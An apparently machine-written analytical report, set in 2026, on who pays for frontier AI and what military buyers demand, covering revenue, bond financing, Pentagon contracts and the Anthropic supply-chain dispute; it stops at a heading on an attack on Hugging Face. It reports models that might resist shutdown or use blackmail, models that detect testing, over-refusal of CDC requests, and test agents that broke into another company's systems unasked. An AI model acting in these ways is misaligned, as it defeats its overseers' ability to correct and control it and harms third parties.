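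The dangers of AI are also harder to calculate. The physicists of 1942 had a precise question about a reaction they largely understood, and they could answer it before anyone exploded a bomb. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a future AI system will resist control. The argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier is probably a better guide to disputes about AI risk. In that argument, experts' estimates were so far apart that a funder could find one to support almost any decision.

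Finally, a government can store a biological weapon for years and still decide not to use it. But funders of an AI system recover their money only when people use it, so they have a reason to deploy it as soon as they can.

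## Spending records on who pays for frontier AI

Customers now pay a large share of frontier AI companies' costs. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that customers paid Anthropic about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion between July and September 2026, though the two companies calculate revenue differently. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives operating losses for the same quarter of $567 million at Anthropic and $10.9 billion at OpenAI. On these figures, customers covered about 97 percent of Anthropic's operating costs and slightly less than half of OpenAI's, and investors had to cover the rest.

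Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that by the end of September it had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding 12 months, up from around 1,500 in 2025. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Few of these customers can be paying for the ability to attack computer networks or escape supervision, so any danger their spending funds is mostly a by-product of what they are buying.

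Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Either customer could have pressed for stricter control of the models more effectively than a million subscribers could.

### Cloud companies and their lenders

The largest sums go into data centres. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, totalled more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Not all of this was for AI. For example, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, but only $51.1 billion of that went to its cloud business.

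These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. Over the past year, the cash they had left after capital spending fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, so they are borrowing more. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

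The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic, for example, buys cloud computing from some of its own investors. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that in November it sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It has also committed to pay for $111 billion of cloud computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Google buys $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud computing, and Google then spends it on chips, the same $1 billion is recorded as investment, revenue and capital spending.

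The amounts in the table overlap in this way, so adding them up would count some of the money several times.

| Who pays | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's customers | about $17 billion | July to September 2026 |
| OpenAI's customers | $10 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Buyers of new Anthropic shares on the stock market | $91.6 billion | November 2026 |
| Technology companies buying Anthropic shares privately | $26 billion | November 2026 |
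| Private investors in OpenAI | $11 billion, the first part of a larger round | By early November 2026 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (capital spending) | $720–740 billion | Forecast for 2026 |
| Buyers of the largest cloud companies' bonds | over $305 billion | Forecast for 2026 |
| Venture capital and other private investors in American AI companies | $109 billion | 2024 |
| Investors in one Anthropic round, including sovereign wealth funds | $30 billion | February 2026 |
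| China's national AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Founded January 2025 |
| Alibaba, a private Chinese company | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) | Promised in February 2025, over three years |
| The Pentagon, under contracts with four developers | at most $800 million | 2025 |
| Donors to OpenAI | about $130 million | From 2015 |

Google and Amazon pay for part of their data centres with profits from advertising and online shopping. People who shop on Amazon therefore help to fund frontier AI without having a say in it, as American taxpayers did with the atomic bomb in 1943.

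### Governments as investors and customers

The Pentagon's four contracts with AI developers are capped at $200 million each, about what Anthropic's customers pay it in a day. Together, the contracts could bring the developers less than 0.3 percent of what the largest cloud companies expect to borrow in 2026. The developers do not need this money to stay in business. But these figures exclude secret spending and anything the Pentagon buys through other companies. A small contract may also be worth more to a developer than its price if it leads to larger ones, as Rogerson's theory of military research would suggest.

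Governments also invest in AI. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, took part. The amount each contributed is not public. These funds want a financial return, but the governments behind them may also want data centres on their territory or early access to new models.

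Private money appears to lead in China too, since Alibaba alone promised more than six times the amount in the national AI fund. The comparison understates the state's role, because Chinese local governments also help companies with investment funds and cheap computing power. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research. In 2024, private investors put about twelve times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

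### What donors started

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. The largest gifts included $30 million in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worried about the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to influence how OpenAI handled them. Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

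At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would use up those donations in less than 14 hours. They mattered because they came early, and without them Microsoft might have had no organisation like OpenAI to invest in, although the same researchers could have found work at Google. Open Philanthropy's grant also shows that fear of dangerous AI can be a reason to fund an AI developer.

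Money may soon flow the other way, from AI companies to charities. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price investors paid in November. The company is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a new charitable fund. That fund, staff pledges and matching gifts from the company could together provide $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Some of this will probably pay for research on AI safety. Researchers who depend on that money might hesitate to recommend anything that would lower Anthropic's share price.

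### Paying for superintelligence

Some investors have funded companies whose stated purpose is to build AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said the company would build only superintelligent AI. It raised $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without having sold anything. Reflection AI, which set out to build superintelligent systems through automated programming, raised $2 billion in October 2025.

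These investors can't plausibly claim that they were only paying for help with invoices. But Sutskever's company promised them AI that was safe as well as powerful, and argued that it would be free from pressure to hurry because it had no products to sell. Its investors may have wanted the equivalent of Carlsmith's fire-resistant table, even if nobody yet knew how to make one.

Self-improving AI has attracted much more money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its central business plan is to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this, and then raised almost $118 billion from those investors. Many of them were probably thinking of its popular coding tools, but funding those tools is hard to separate from funding self-improving AI, because Anthropic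 uses similar tools in its own research.

The large cloud companies describe their spending to shareholders in more ordinary terms. Amazon's managers said in October that its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and he found no mentions by Amazon or Google that quarter.

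### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must give investors a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic's filing ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, used 38 pages for its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

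Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It wrote that its models might resist being shut down, or use blackmail to keep running. If models help build their successors, errors could pass from one to the next without anyone noticing, and new models could arrive faster than the company can test them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident, so the victims could not count on being paid.

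In a draft that reporters saw in September, Anthropic admitted that it cannot fully check its models' safety, because they may detect that they are being tested. The company described safety work as expensive, with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research in one sample week in July.

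Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic was selling. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83. Around half of the institutions that applied got no shares, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

### Whether investors believed the warning

Buyers could read the warning in the prospectus, but they may not have believed it. Companies list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over disclosed risks. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Experienced investors may skim these lists.

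According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned two months before the sale, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent.

Even an investor who agreed with that colleague might have bought the shares. Suppose he expects them to double in value if humanity survives, while a safe government bond would return 5 percent. If everyone dies, both are worthless. A 10 percent chance of extinction therefore lowers the expected value of each by a tenth, and the shares remain just as attractive relative to the bond. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The danger cancels out, much as it does in Tan's model of a race, as long as the investor cares only about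 money and thinks his purchase makes no difference to the outcome.

An investor has a stronger financial reason to worry about a billion-dollar disaster than about extinction. If criminals used Claude to shut down a country's hospitals, for example, Anthropic's shares might collapse while most other investments kept their value. The analyst Trevor Noren took this view, telling the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing.

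The warnings may have lowered the price. In September reporters expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, and in November investors bought shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic's growth had slowed, and technology shares had fallen in the meantime. The Nasdaq index was down more than 11 percent since early October, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of the difference came from fear of a catastrophe.

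Anthropic's founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders could do little to make the company move more cautiously or more quickly.

### Which customers pay for control

Customers may have more influence than shareholders, depending on who the customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, compares four markets for AI: businesses, governments, consumers, and the developers themselves. The researchers interviewed dozens of people in industry, government and civil society, and present their conclusions as possibilities that depend on how the markets develop.

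They expect businesses and governments to demand the most safety because these buyers tend to avoid risk. Amodei similarly said in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Consumers usually know less about what they buy, and much of the harm from a consumer product may fall on other people. If this is right, Anthropic's business customers should push harder for control than OpenAI's subscribers do. OpenAI is now courting businesses too, with a cheap model for work such as processing invoices, so it may face more pressure for control.

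A developer faces the least outside pressure when it uses its own models, whether to design better AI or to choose which advertisements people see. CNAS warns that governments would struggle to manage the dangers of this internal use. Anthropic's plan to use AI to develop better AI would make internal use more important, because the better a model is at AI research, the more the company gains by using it before anyone else can. Even very demanding customers could then never see a developer's most dangerous model.

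Even cautious customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects other people. CNAS therefore recommends clearer legal liability and support for AI insurance, and wants developers to tell the government about severe risks from models they use internally. Governments could also make safety a requirement for the models they buy.

If one company dominated the market, the government might depend on it too much to discipline it. With many companies selling powerful models, though, it would be harder to keep the models away from dangerous users or to agree on common safety practices. CNAS also considers a market in which many customers settle for cheap models that are good enough for their work. This would leave less revenue to pay for the most capable models, which might slow the race even without an agreement to slow down.

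### If investors stopped paying

Investors have already reacted badly to the cost of AI. The combined market value of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell by nearly $900 billion after they published their results for the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some lenders are also becoming choosier about which data centres they will finance. An older Morgan Stanley forecast, quoted in the Bank of England's *All chips in!*, put spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028 at $2.9 trillion, with about half coming from outside capital. If investors and lenders lost confidence, much of that construction could therefore stop.

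A crash would affect developers unevenly. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised by early November would cover about three months of operating losses at its recent rate. Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash, enough to keep going for a long time even though it owes cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years. A crash might therefore leave fewer frontier developers. Like a merger, this could slow the race but make a coup easier.

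Data centres would still be usable if the companies that paid for them failed. Google expects its servers to last about six years, and an owner with idle machines would have good reason to rent them out cheaply. Developers short of money might cut safety work first, because its returns are unclear, or accept customers they would once have refused. A fall in investment would probably delay the most expensive new models, but this would count as pacing only if safety work continued while everything else slowed down.

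### Criminals as buyers

Criminals would lose little in a crash, because they can use models that other people have already paid for. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Developers of open models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can keep a copy even if the developer goes bankrupt. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England warned the same month that open models can cost less to run than private ones and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Groups linked to governments also use AI tools in cyberattacks, as Bengio and colleagues note, though nobody has systematic data on how common or serious most criminal uses of AI are.

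Very little of the money criminals spend on AI reaches the developers. A gang that downloads an open model pays only for the computers to run it, and a gang that buys resold access pays the reseller, who may be using stolen accounts. Even if 10,000 gangs each paid a developer $10,000 a year, the total of $100 million would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Victims of cybercrime are a much better source of income for AI developers than the criminals are. A bank that faces more attacks has more reason to pay for a model that can find the flaws in its software before attackers do. Crime can therefore increase the funding for a dangerous capability even if criminals pay almost nothing for it.

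## Contracts and policies showing what military buyers ask for

Armed forces are the largest lawful buyers of deliberately dangerous technology, but people disagree about how much control they want to keep over it. One view is that armies value obedience more than any other buyer. A weapon that ignores a ceasefire or fires on its own side can be worse than no weapon, so military buyers should be willing to pay for control and should reject AI that they cannot stop. The opposing view is that the slower side in a war is at a disadvantage. If a machine can choose a target in one second and its operator needs thirty to approve the choice, the side that stops requiring approval shoots first, and its enemy then has to do the same. Chan and colleagues feared a race of this kind.

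A military buyer can fit both descriptions by wanting weapons that obey commanders but don't need an order for every action. We can see what such buyers want from their contracts, and how much they want it from how they respond when a supplier refuses.

### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The companies were to develop AI agents for national security work. Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) notes that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

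xAI won its contract days after the "MechaHitler" posts by its chatbot, Grok. Such a public failure of control evidently did not put the buyer off, although officials had probably chosen the company before it happened.

Much more became public in September 2026, when *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that its publisher, the news site The Intercept, had obtained by suing the government. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". All four contracts also provided for the companies and the Pentagon to exchange information, so they were closer to joint projects than to software sales.

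The Pentagon's contracts also required the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that it could "avoid strategic surprise", according to clauses quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group. This requirement suggests that the Pentagon cares about control. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that the companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, and would prefer independent assessors.

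Biddle describes no request for AI that its owners could not control. But the Pentagon blacked out large parts of the documents, and it would probably not describe its most sensitive projects in papers it released to a reporter.

### A model that rarely says no

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to rank targets for drone strikes. Armed forces choose targets as part of their job, so they have a reason to want a model that refuses fewer requests.

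The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one of the released documents, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract labelled "P00003", required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models" for national security problems. The document defined these as models that "have minimal refusal rates", but did not specify which problems they were for or which requests they should stop refusing. In a separate document, signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with the same label.

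OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected this wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard this. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he did not know exactly what it was. He promised a full explanation but then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said P00003 was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when. A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase did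 not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The public cannot check this, because the Pentagon blacked out everything under the same heading in the contract update OpenAI signed on 27 February. The Intercept is also not a neutral party, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the Pentagon proposed the wording, and that proposal is the best evidence of what it wanted.

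The Pentagon may have got something similar from Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed in April to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own safety settings.

A model that seldom refuses its commander's orders is different from one he cannot control. If an officer orders armed drones to fire on a crowd and changes his mind a minute later, drones that seldom refuse will open fire and then stop, while drones outside his control might ignore both orders. Low refusal rates therefore do little to make a loss of control more likely, but they could make forced submission easier, because they remove the check that reluctant human soldiers provide. A model that obeys every order would also obey a mutinous officer or a spy who had stolen a password.

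Many refusals are mistakes. In 2025 one of Anthropic's commercial models refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Officials who ask for fewer refusals may only want to avoid such mistakes, although Khlaaf thinks the Pentagon's phrase probably meant a model with few safeguards or none.

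### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon, and the dispute produced a detailed public record. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch the model off.

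In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws were not written to deal with.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect buyers to insist on control, but here the seller insisted on it and the Pentagon wanted the limit removed. That does not prove that the Pentagon planned to let Claude run weapons by itself; its stated objection was that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions.

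In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He made two threats that seem to contradict each other. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

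Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March, yet a day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

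The main obstacle at the end was reportedly surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites reporting that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude on data bought in bulk about Americans, such as their locations and the websites they visit. Anthropic would have allowed work on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. Michael replied that Anthropic was trying to stop the military from using publicly available information. Such data can help find foreign spies or a government's critics, and the request does not show which the Pentagon had in mind.

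### Two courts and two kinds of control

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official policy. The first law applied only where there was a danger of sabotage, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

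In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent. The Pentagon had argued that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this concern reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of them had said at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted.

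On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings before (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the September ruling stands, and contractors who use Claude in federal work still face legal risks (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

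The government's lawyers treated a model that might not follow orders in battle as a threat to national security, which supports the view that armed forces want weapons that obey. Every current model is somewhat unpredictable, and the Pentagon kept buying other models, but it would not accept a supplier's limits on what it could order a model to do.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a democratic case for the Pentagon's position. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports an opposing view from 17 former officials, who warned that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard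 the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban. Suppliers who saw what happened to Anthropic may decide not to ask for limits.

### What the refusal cost and who filled the gap

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the penalties could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the ban meant for them. At least one partner dropped Claude for a competitor's model in its work for a federal agency. A court suspended many of the penalties in March.

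Anthropic could afford this. A $3 billion loss, for example, would equal about 16 days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Investors still paid record sums for its shares in November.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon had also asked it for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. OpenAI argues that its deal protects people better than Anthropic's did because the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety systems, and its staff with security clearance stay involved. A person familiar with the terms told The Verge, as quoted in Transformer, that the deal lets the military do anything technically legal.

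After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon within days added a clause to their contract that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The ban covers personal data bought from companies, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over such data, so its refusal may have led to some protection in a rival's contract, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as accidental.

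In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for work on its classified networks, for "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. TechSpot notes that Reflection had not yet released a model. One company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to SecurityWeek.

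| Company | Terms for military use | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Excluded, and fighting the exclusion in court |
| OpenAI | Any lawful use, with an added clause on domestic surveillance | Supplies classified networks |
| Google | Any lawful use, and reportedly adjusts safety settings on request | Agreement for classified networks |
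| The six other companies | "Lawful operational use" | Agreements for classified networks |

Michael told reporters that by September about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the negotiations, so he had reason to make the change sound easy, but nobody disputes that the Pentagon found replacements within months.

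This fits Grace's argument about replaceable developers. One company's refusal delayed the buyer and required some extra effort, but did not stop it. The government also still used some of Anthropic's work. According to news reports cited by the Californian court, the National Security Agency began using Mythos Preview, the model known for its ability to attack computer networks, in April.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

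If the Pentagon can use AI for anything lawful, its own rules matter more than its suppliers' terms. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The directive allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, provided their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could satisfy this by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, without approving each shot. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

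TechSpot reports that the Pentagon has responded to concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by saying that such uses would be illegal. For autonomous weapons this is at best incomplete, since the directive includes a process for approving them. Because the directive is a policy and not a law, a future secretary could also loosen it without Congress's approval. A contract that allows every lawful use would then allow more than it did when the company signed it.

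The value of the reviews depends on the quality of the testing behind them. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, finds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and to assess the risk to civilians. Compulsory testing is a form of control that costs money and delays deliveries, and the Pentagon, as a military buyer, chose to have less of it.

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget request, the first to give them their own line. That is about 17 times the combined ceiling of the four contracts with AI developers, and it includes $9.4 billion for aerial drones. Much of the money is for aircraft and boats, many of which still have a remote pilot, so the total is a poor measure of how much human control the military wants to give up.

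### Why jamming favours drones that finish alone

The war in Ukraine has given armed forces a practical reason to want attack drones that don't need a pilot. A small attack drone sends video by radio to its pilot, who steers it into the target. Both sides jam these signals, which are also weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and hills or buildings come between it and the pilot. Many drones therefore miss in the last few hundred metres.

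One solution is a cheap computer on the drone that recognises the target in the video. The pilot locks on to a vehicle, and the drone completes the attack even if it loses the signal. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that this autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten, and the savings would easily cover the cost of the computer.

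This is an unusual kind of by-product danger. The army wants the drone to destroy things, but it gives up control over the last seconds only because the enemy has made control unreliable. It would presumably prefer to be able to call off an attack if it could keep a working radio link at the same price. Armies do pay for ways to keep control. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a long optical fibre that the enemy cannot jam. C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Doodle Labs, which had equipped jam-resistant drones in Ukraine, was looking for new factory sites in Europe and the United States because of high demand.

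A drone that can only follow the truck its pilot chose has almost no chance of escaping human control more broadly, much like the self-driving car in the Singapore Consensus. The worry is what militaries will automate next. If the enemy jams the signal before the pilot can choose a truck, the drone has to find one by itself. If hundreds of drones arrive together, the defender has no time to approve each shot. In the same month, the US Marine Corps chose an autonomous gun called Bullfrog for its air defences because the threat from drones was growing. Each step looks reasonable to the officer who takes it, as it does to the insurance company that gradually hands over its claims.

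Speed affects decisions at headquarters too. Military officials say they need AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. But researchers have found that when time is short, models acting as military decision-makers lean towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The American military used advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran in 2026 and said that people made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). How much protection this provides depends on whether those people had time to disagree with the AI.

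Paul Lushenko, an American army officer who studies military technology, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023). He found that they could approve of using AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. The questions were about hypothetical situations, so the answers can't establish what officers would do in combat. Still, if distrust doesn't lead officers to oppose a weapon, military buyers may provide less market discipline than the first view suggests.

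### What is known about China

American military buyers often point to China to justify moving quickly, but outsiders know much less about Chinese military contracts than American ones. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military bodies and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, particularly drones. The study estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon at the time. It covered only public contracts, so it missed secret work.

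C4ISRNET reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train their own defence systems. If the report is right, American and other paying customers have helped finance a rival army's research, even if neither company sold anything to it.

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, which has strong reason to fear weapons that might not obey it. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden agreed that people rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little, since neither is known to have wanted AI to make that decision. The agreement does not cover drones, where a faster machine has an immediate advantage and a mistake is much less likely to destroy a country.

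### When the state holds a developer back

Governments also restrain the developers they buy from. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, even though the president's order on the subject disclaims any licensing requirement.

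Within four months, the same government punished Anthropic for limiting what officials could do with Claude and stopped it from selling its best models to others. Both actions gave the government more say over who uses powerful AI and for what. Export controls do not prevent a company from building a dangerous model or using it internally, so they work better against foreign armies and criminals than against a loss of control.

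In October 2026 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million tell the Pentagon more about their models. According to Vincent, these companies would have to report who has access to their models, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or taken actions that nobody asked for. They would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they knew it was serious, and 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of a model.

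Such reports would help a military buyer notice a system slipping out of control. They would be less useful to anyone worried about forced submission, because the companies would report to the Pentagon, and the bill requires reports on the suppliers' conduct, not on the orders officials give the models.

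## What AI companies did when safety and profit conflicted

Banks and Gillibrand want companies to report when a model takes actions nobody asked for. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, a few months before they proposed their bill. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company where developers share models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. Over the next five months, the leading developers had to choose between safety and speed several times, and their choices give some idea of how much they will sacrifice for safety.

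### The attack on Hugging Face

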